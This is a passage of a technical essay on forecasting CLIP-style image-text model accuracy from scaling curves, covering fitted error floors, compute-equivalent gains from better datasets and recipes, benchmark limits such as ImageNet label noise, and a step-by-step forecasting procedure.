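The floors do not seem to measure the limits of either the task or the training method. CLIP's retrieval floor drops by more than half with the constant learning rate. A floor set by the task, for example by wrong labels, would hardly change with the learning rate, and a floor set by the training method should rise, because the constant rate produces worse models. The openMaMMUT model, which used the better schedule, has an ImageNet error of 19.7%, slightly below the 19.8% floor from the constant-rate fit.

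The exponents change along with the floors. MaMMUT's exponent on ImageNet rises from 0.233 to 0.379 as its floor rises, and CLIP's on retrieval falls from 0.230 to 0.123 as its floor falls. Close to the data, the changes in exponent and floor largely offset each other, so forecasts there can still hold, but the fits can't support a claim about the highest accuracy CLIP could ever reach.

If each exponent stays at its fitted value, the change in L/14 results from 3.07 to 12.8 billion samples implies floors of about 14% for CLIP and 15% for MaMMUT, instead of the forecast 11.1% and 7.6%. These estimates include any harm from repeating data, so they are probably too high for fresh data. They still suggest that most of the difference between the two forecast floors was an artefact of the fit.

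### Choosing a curve by how well it extrapolates

In 2022, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared how well different formulas extrapolated on 72 image-classification tasks, which combined six networks, four datasets (including ImageNet and CIFAR-100) and three numbers of labelled examples per class. They fitted each formula to the first half of the range of training examples and tested it on the second half. They compared predicted and true error rates on a log scale, so predicting 11% when the true rate is 10% counts as badly as predicting 44% when it is 40%.

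They also used a simulation to show that a power law with a floor can give wrong predictions even when the true curve eventually has that shape. They trained a simple classifier on a task in which 20% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the lowest possible error was known. As the training set grew, the classifier's error first stayed near the level of guessing, then fell quickly, and only later followed a power law above the floor. The formula misjudged this last stage unless the team left the small training sets out of the fit.

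Their own formula includes the error from random guessing, $E_0$:

$$\frac{E-E_\infty}{(E_0-E)^{k}} = b\,n^{-a}$$

where n is the number of training examples and k is fitted. With k = 0 this is the ordinary power law with a floor. With k above zero, the denominator approaches zero as the error approaches guessing level, which keeps the predicted error from rising above $E_0$ however small n is. Once the error is well below $E_0$, the denominator changes slowly and the curve is close to a power law again. The team reports that this form extrapolated more accurately than three older ones in image classification, translation and language modelling.

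The offset B in the CLIP curve serves a similar purpose, and Nezhurina and colleagues followed the same principle when they used held-out runs to choose the formula with a floor. But both tests extrapolate only a short way. The 2022 test only doubles the number of training examples, and the held-out CLIP runs used at most 4.6 times the compute of the lower threshold. The formula that predicts best over this range could still be less accurate than another over a larger one.

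### Forecasts still without an outcome

Cherti and colleagues also made forecasts for 68 billion samples of LAION-2B.

| Model | ImageNet | MS-COCO images, Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| H/14 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| g/14 | 80.7 | 75.9 |
| G/14 | 81.9 | 77.0 |

LAION's later g/14 and G/14 do not test these figures, since even the G/14 reached only about 39 billion samples across all its phases. The full G/14 run would take 5.6 times the compute of the 2022 H/14 and about 29 passes over LAION-2B. The line has no term for repeated data or a floor, and both would lower the result. Li, Wang and Xie's G/14 reached 83.0%, but it was trained on DataComp with a different recipe, so it doesn't test the forecast either.

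The line that Cherti and colleagues fitted to models trained on OpenAI's data has a larger exponent than the line for LAION. Extending it gives a forecast of about 84.5% on ImageNet for a G/14 trained on 34 billion samples of WIT-400M, four points more than the forecast for LAION-2B. That run would repeat the data 85 times, but the line was fitted to only three models, each trained for 32 passes over the data. Only OpenAI could train the model, because the dataset is private.

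## What can these curves tell a forecaster of AI capabilities?

A forecaster can use scaling curves to predict what accuracy a given recipe and data source will reach with more compute, but not what accuracy the best model anywhere will have by a given date. This is because the runs behind each curve share a data source and much the same training method. The best score at a future date also depends on how quickly people find better data and methods, and on how much they spend.

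One extra term connects the two forecasts. If better data and methods let a run do the work of g times as much compute, the power law becomes

$$E = b\,(gC)^{-a}$$

where E is the error, C the compute and a the scaling exponent. A fixed-recipe curve keeps g at 1. A forecast for a date needs estimates of both C and g, and g has grown a great deal for CLIP.

### Better data as extra compute

After 13 billion samples of LAION-2B, L/14 scored 73.1% on ImageNet, close to the 73.4% that the curve fitted by Cherti and colleagues gives for its compute. The same architecture scored 79.2% after about as many samples of DataComp-1.4B. The extra compute needed to reach that score with LAION data follows from the ratio of the errors:

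$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}=\left(\frac{E_1}{E_2}\right)^{1/a}=\left(\frac{26.9}{20.8}\right)^{1/0.1114}\approx 10$$

The next table repeats the calculation for two other datasets and for finding MS-COCO images from captions, where the LAION exponent is 0.08.

| L/14 trained on | ImageNet | Equivalent LAION compute | MS-COCO, Recall@5 | Equivalent LAION compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 73.1 | 1 | 69.2 | 1 |
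| DataComp-1.4B | 79.2 | 10 times | 69.9 | 1.3 times |
| MetaCLIP-2.5B | 79.2 | 10 times | 71.4 | 2.5 times |
| DFN-2B | 81.4 | 28 times | 73.2 | 6 times |

Results from larger LAION models support the ImageNet figures. H/14 used 5.7 times the compute of this L/14 and scored 78.0%. G/14 used 10 to 18 times as much, depending on how one counts its shortened samples, and scored 80.1%. The choice of formula matters little. With the 11.1% floor and 0.227 exponent that Nezhurina and colleagues fitted, using DataComp is equivalent to using 9 times the compute, and using DFN is equivalent to using 27 times.

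The choice of baseline matters more. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's filter to their own pool of web pairs, L/14 scored 75.5% instead of 73.1%, perhaps because their training settings were better. Against the 75.5% baseline, DataComp's improvement is equivalent to using only about 4 times the compute, and DFN's to about 12 times.

Part of the gain for DataComp and DFN comes from filters that used ImageNet images. For B/16, switching from LAION-2B to DFN's data had the same effect as using about 14 times the compute, but only 4 times when Fang and colleagues did not fine-tune the filter on ImageNet and two retrieval sets. However, MetaCLIP matched DataComp without using ImageNet images.

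Filtering also takes compute, but not enough to change the conclusion. Training a model takes about three times as much compute per sample as running it, so scoring 12.8 billion candidate pairs with a B/32 takes about 3% of the compute needed to train an L/14 on as many samples. Scoring them with an L/14 takes about a third, but a dataset filtered once can be used for many training runs.

The retrieval figures are less precise because the two studies' scores for the same LAION model differ by 0.6 points. They still show that g depends on the task. DataComp's advantage over LAION is equivalent to using ten times the compute on ImageNet, but less than twice the compute on retrieval.

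These gains came in steps that no scaling curve could have predicted, and more may follow. DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, reports that better data selection alone made training up to eight times as efficient with the standard CLIP loss. The company has a commercial interest in the claim, but a gain of that size is plausible given the results above.

### The best zero-shot scores since 2021

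Two of the most accurate recent models come from large company laboratories. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added a captioning loss to SigLIP's match-or-mismatch loss. The last fifth of training also used losses that teach the image encoder to give consistent features for partial or masked views of a picture. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the ordinary contrastive loss, improved the rest of the recipe, and then tuned the model on 22 million captioned videos.

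| Year | Model | ImageNet | Image width in pixels | Samples seen | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI CLIP, L/14 | 76.2 | 336 | 12.8 billion | 400 million, private |
| 2022 | OpenCLIP, H/14 | 78.0 | 224 | 34 billion | 2.3 billion, public |
| 2023 | OpenCLIP, G/14 | 80.1 | 224 | 39 billion | 2.3 billion, public |
| 2023 | DFN, H/14 | 83.4 | 224 | 39 billion | 5 billion, filtered |
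| 2025 | SigLIP 2, g/16 | 85.0 | 384 | 40 billion | 12 billion, private |
| 2025 | Perception Encoder, G/14 | 85.4 | 448 | 86 billion | 5.4 billion |

Some of the rise comes from larger images. SigLIP 2's g/16 scores 84.5% at 256 pixels and 85.0% at 384. The effect is bigger for small models such as B/16, which gains 3.0 points between 224 and 512 pixels.

Newer models have not always scored higher. Meta CLIP 2 (2025), trained on web pairs in many languages, reached 81.3% with an H/14. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a family of Meta models on more than 15 billion pairs from Facebook and Instagram, and the H-size model reached 83.3%. They call their zero-shot results state of the art, but they did not compare them with the largest SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder models. Other recent work has different aims, such as matching words to individual patches of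 an image (*TIPSv2*, 2026).

The record also depends on what counts as zero-shot. According to Cherti and colleagues, the Google models LiT, BASIC and CoCa had scored 85.2%, 85.7% and 86.1% by 2022. All three had trained on JFT, a private collection of labelled pictures. Researchers could match 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT labels. Mishra and colleagues note that a new optimiser later improved BASIC by 2%, which would put it near 88%. The 2025 models in the table set no record if a forecaster counts these models.

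### How much would a forecaster have foreseen in 2022?

In December 2022, a forecaster who used the LAION curve and correctly guessed SigLIP 2's compute would have predicted a score of 79.5% for the model, which scored 84.5% in February 2025. The best LAION model of 2022 scored 78.0%, so the forecaster would have predicted 1.5 points of a 6.5-point improvement. At 256 pixels, SigLIP 2's g/16 processes 256 patches per image, the same number as OpenCLIP's g/14, so it should need about 291 GMAC per sample, or 1.2 × 10¹³ GMAC for 40 billion samples. SigLIP 2's additional losses make the true compute higher, but doubling the estimate raises the forecast only to 81.0%.

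The steeper line for models trained on OpenAI's data would have given about 83%. But that line was based on only three models, and nobody in 2022 had a good reason to expect future datasets to behave more like OpenAI's than like LAION's.

SigLIP's loss doesn't seem to explain the rest of the improvement. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained SigLIP on DataComp-1.4B, its curve was similar to CLIP's or slightly worse. The other changes in SigLIP 2 did help, since its L/16 model reached 82.5%, compared with 80.5% for the first SigLIP, using the same data source and number of samples. On the LAION curve, the same gain would take about 2.6 times the compute.

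Bolya and colleagues measured the effect of the recipe more directly, using an L/14 with a fixed set of 2.3 billion pairs and a fixed amount of compute. They first halved the compute by training mostly on smaller images, with no loss of accuracy. They then used the saved compute for larger batches and twice as many samples. These changes, together with a different optimiser, larger images at the end of training and two changes to the network, raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points. The same changes, plus stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and changes of brightness), raised average accuracy over ImageNet and its five shifted versions by 5.7 points.

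The new recipe also improved with model size at least as fast as the old one, and distinctly faster on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. A better recipe can therefore change the exponent as well as g, at least on the harder tests.

Similar gains go back further in ordinary image classification. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how much compute, data and algorithms had each contributed to progress on ImageNet, and found that algorithms had mattered about as much as compute. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

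Applying this rate to the 26 months before SigLIP 2 makes g about 7.4 and raises the forecast from 79.5% to 83.6%, much closer to the actual 84.5%. But the ends of the rate's interval give forecasts of 81.1% and 87.6%. That range is as wide as the whole improvement from 78.0% to 84.5%, and it excludes uncertainty about compute. The rate estimate also comes from models trained on labelled images, so its good fit to CLIP could be partly luck.

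Forecasters who extrapolate trends over time don't need to estimate C and g separately. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so forecasters can plot models' scores against their release dates. The slope reflects growth in spending as well as better data and methods. Forecasters can use it to predict when models will reach a given score, provided the combined rate of progress from these sources stays the same, but not how accurate a particular training run will be.

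### What does an ImageNet score say about capability?

Even a correct forecast of ImageNet accuracy is only a limited guide to what a model can do. Some of the remaining error comes from the labels, since many pictures show several objects but originally had only one label. SigLIP 2's g/16 scores 85.0% with the original labels and 88.5% on ImageNet-ReaL, which corrects them and accepts more than one answer. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) compared models of this kind on ImageNet and on a version with more accurate labels, and analysed the effect of label noise on SigLIP 2, the best of those models.

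The size of an improvement among the strongest models can also depend on the test. Going from SigLIP 2's L/16 at 256 pixels to its g/16 at 384 cuts error by 14% on the original ImageNet labels, 9% on ReaL and 29% on ObjectNet. Some of the gain on the original labels may come from better guesses about which of several correct answers the annotators chose, while ObjectNet leaves more room for real improvement.

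Accuracy on ReaL has little room left to improve. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison of linear probes, seven strong encoders score between 90.3% and 90.9% on ReaL, but between 78.8% and 89.0% on ImageNet-A. An encoder could therefore become much better at recognising difficult photographs while gaining less than a point on ReaL.

Unlike a ceiling caused by labels, the limit in a fitted curve applies only to one training recipe. Wang and colleagues fitted a limit of 23.3% error for a SigLIP H/14 trained on 100 billion unfiltered pairs, but models trained with other data and methods had reached lower error years earlier. OpenCLIP's H/14 had 22.0% error in 2022, and DFN's H/14 had 16.6% in 2023.

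Averaging over several tests doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on which tests are included. On ImageNet and its five shifted versions, the 2022 OpenCLIP H/14 averages 72.3% and Perception Encoder averages 86.6%. The average error fell by half, while error on ImageNet alone fell by only a third. The 35-task VTAB+ average has the opposite bias, since it includes tasks on which scale has hardly helped.

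ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how well an encoder works inside a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by their average score on 11 benchmarks, including questions about charts and documents.

| Encoder | Image width in pixels | Average with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, So400m/14 (400 million parameters) | 384 | 54.5 |
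| Perception Encoder, G/14 | 448 | 51.9 |
| MetaCLIP 2, G/14 | 224 | 50.8 |
| SigLIP 2, B/16 | 384 | 50.8 |

Perception Encoder scores higher than the SigLIP 2 So400m on ImageNet (85.4% against 84.1%) but lower here. Bolya and colleagues found that its most useful features for such tasks are in intermediate layers, so a test that uses the last layer could understate its performance. The small SigLIP 2 B/16 matches a much larger MetaCLIP 2 encoder, perhaps because its input images are larger.

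*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that the ranking of three encoders by zero-shot accuracy was reversed when they were used inside a frozen language model. Three encoders are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that changing the training objective can move the two abilities in opposite directions.

Mishra and colleagues saw a similar conflict in commercial use. Replacing their H-size model's text encoder with a language model lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 77.1%, but raised the model's score for matching Instagram videos to similar advertisements from 62.4 to 67.0, where guessing scores 50. A forecaster who watched only ImageNet would have concluded that the change made the model worse.

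### Are language models harder to predict?

Researchers have had mixed success in forecasting how language models will do on particular tasks. They usually start from the pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next word. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with this loss. In only 39% of cases did performance closely follow a linear trend after a suitable transformation. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

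*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) suggests that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but that of one wrong answer from 15% to 35%. The model now chooses the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before. A forecast of accuracy therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

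CLIP's zero-shot classification involves the same kind of comparison, with 999 wrong answers on ImageNet. But the task closely resembles pre-training, because both involve picking the text that best matches a picture. The ImageNet score also averages over 50,000 pictures, and the CLIP studies fit error directly to compute instead of predicting the loss first. These differences probably help explain why ImageNet curves are smoother than those for many language tasks. CLIP's results are much less regular on counting and distance estimation, which captions rarely describe.

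*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that for language models, too, each dataset has its own slope and irreducible loss, so an exponent from one dataset need not apply to another. The paper predicts loss from scale, then benchmark accuracy from loss. Meta used this common two-step method for Llama 3, and its forecast for a set of school science questions was only slightly too low after an extrapolation over about four orders of magnitude in compute. No published CLIP forecast has proved accurate over that large an extrapolation.

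*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) provides some of the best evidence across many tasks. It replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's mean absolute error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks outside its training data. So the difficulty of forecasting language models' accuracy comes partly from the formulas, and prediction is possible even when tasks follow curves of different shapes.

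A simple extrapolation missed G/14's scores on 15 image tests by 1.3 points, which is similar to an error of 2%. But that extrapolation covered less than a threefold increase in compute, and the two sets of tasks have little in common, so we can't tell from these errors which kind of model is more predictable.

### Using a curve to make a forecast

To predict how accurate a CLIP H/14 would be on ImageNet after training on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp-1.4B, a careful forecaster could proceed as follows.

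1. Settle what counts as the answer. Prompts, image size and the use of labelled pictures can each change the score by more than a larger model would.
2. Use a curve from the same data source and recipe. This run needs about 4.6 × 10¹² GFLOPs, for which the DataComp curve of Nezhurina and colleagues gives 81.2%.
3. Try a second formula. Extending the curve from L/14's compute at a constant slope also gives 81.2%, so the floor makes no difference at this distance.
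4. Adjust for anything the new run does differently. This one repeats its data much more than the runs behind the curve did. L/14 fell 0.4 points short of its forecast under the same conditions, which suggests about 80.8%.
5. Base the range on earlier forecasting errors, because the intervals from the fit have been too narrow. The curve's worst miss on held-out runs was 1.4 points, so a range of roughly 79.4% to 82.2% is reasonable.
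6. Compare the forecast with a guess that needs no curve. L/14 has already scored 79.2% on this data, so the expected gain is only 1.6 points, about the size of the possible error.
7. Check whether another recipe has already done better. Li, Wang and Xie trained an H/14 on DataComp mostly with shrunken images and reached 81.8%, for less compute. The forecast of 80.8% may be right for the standard recipe, but it is already too low as a forecast of the best H/14 on this dataset.
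8. If the question concerns a date, estimate future compute and the growth of g separately, and carry the uncertainty of both into the answer. For SigLIP 2, the uncertainty in g alone covered 6.5 points.
9. If the question concerns an ability such as reading charts or counting objects, measure that ability at several scales and fit a curve to those results. If they show no steady trend, give a wide range instead of borrowing the exponent from ImageNet.
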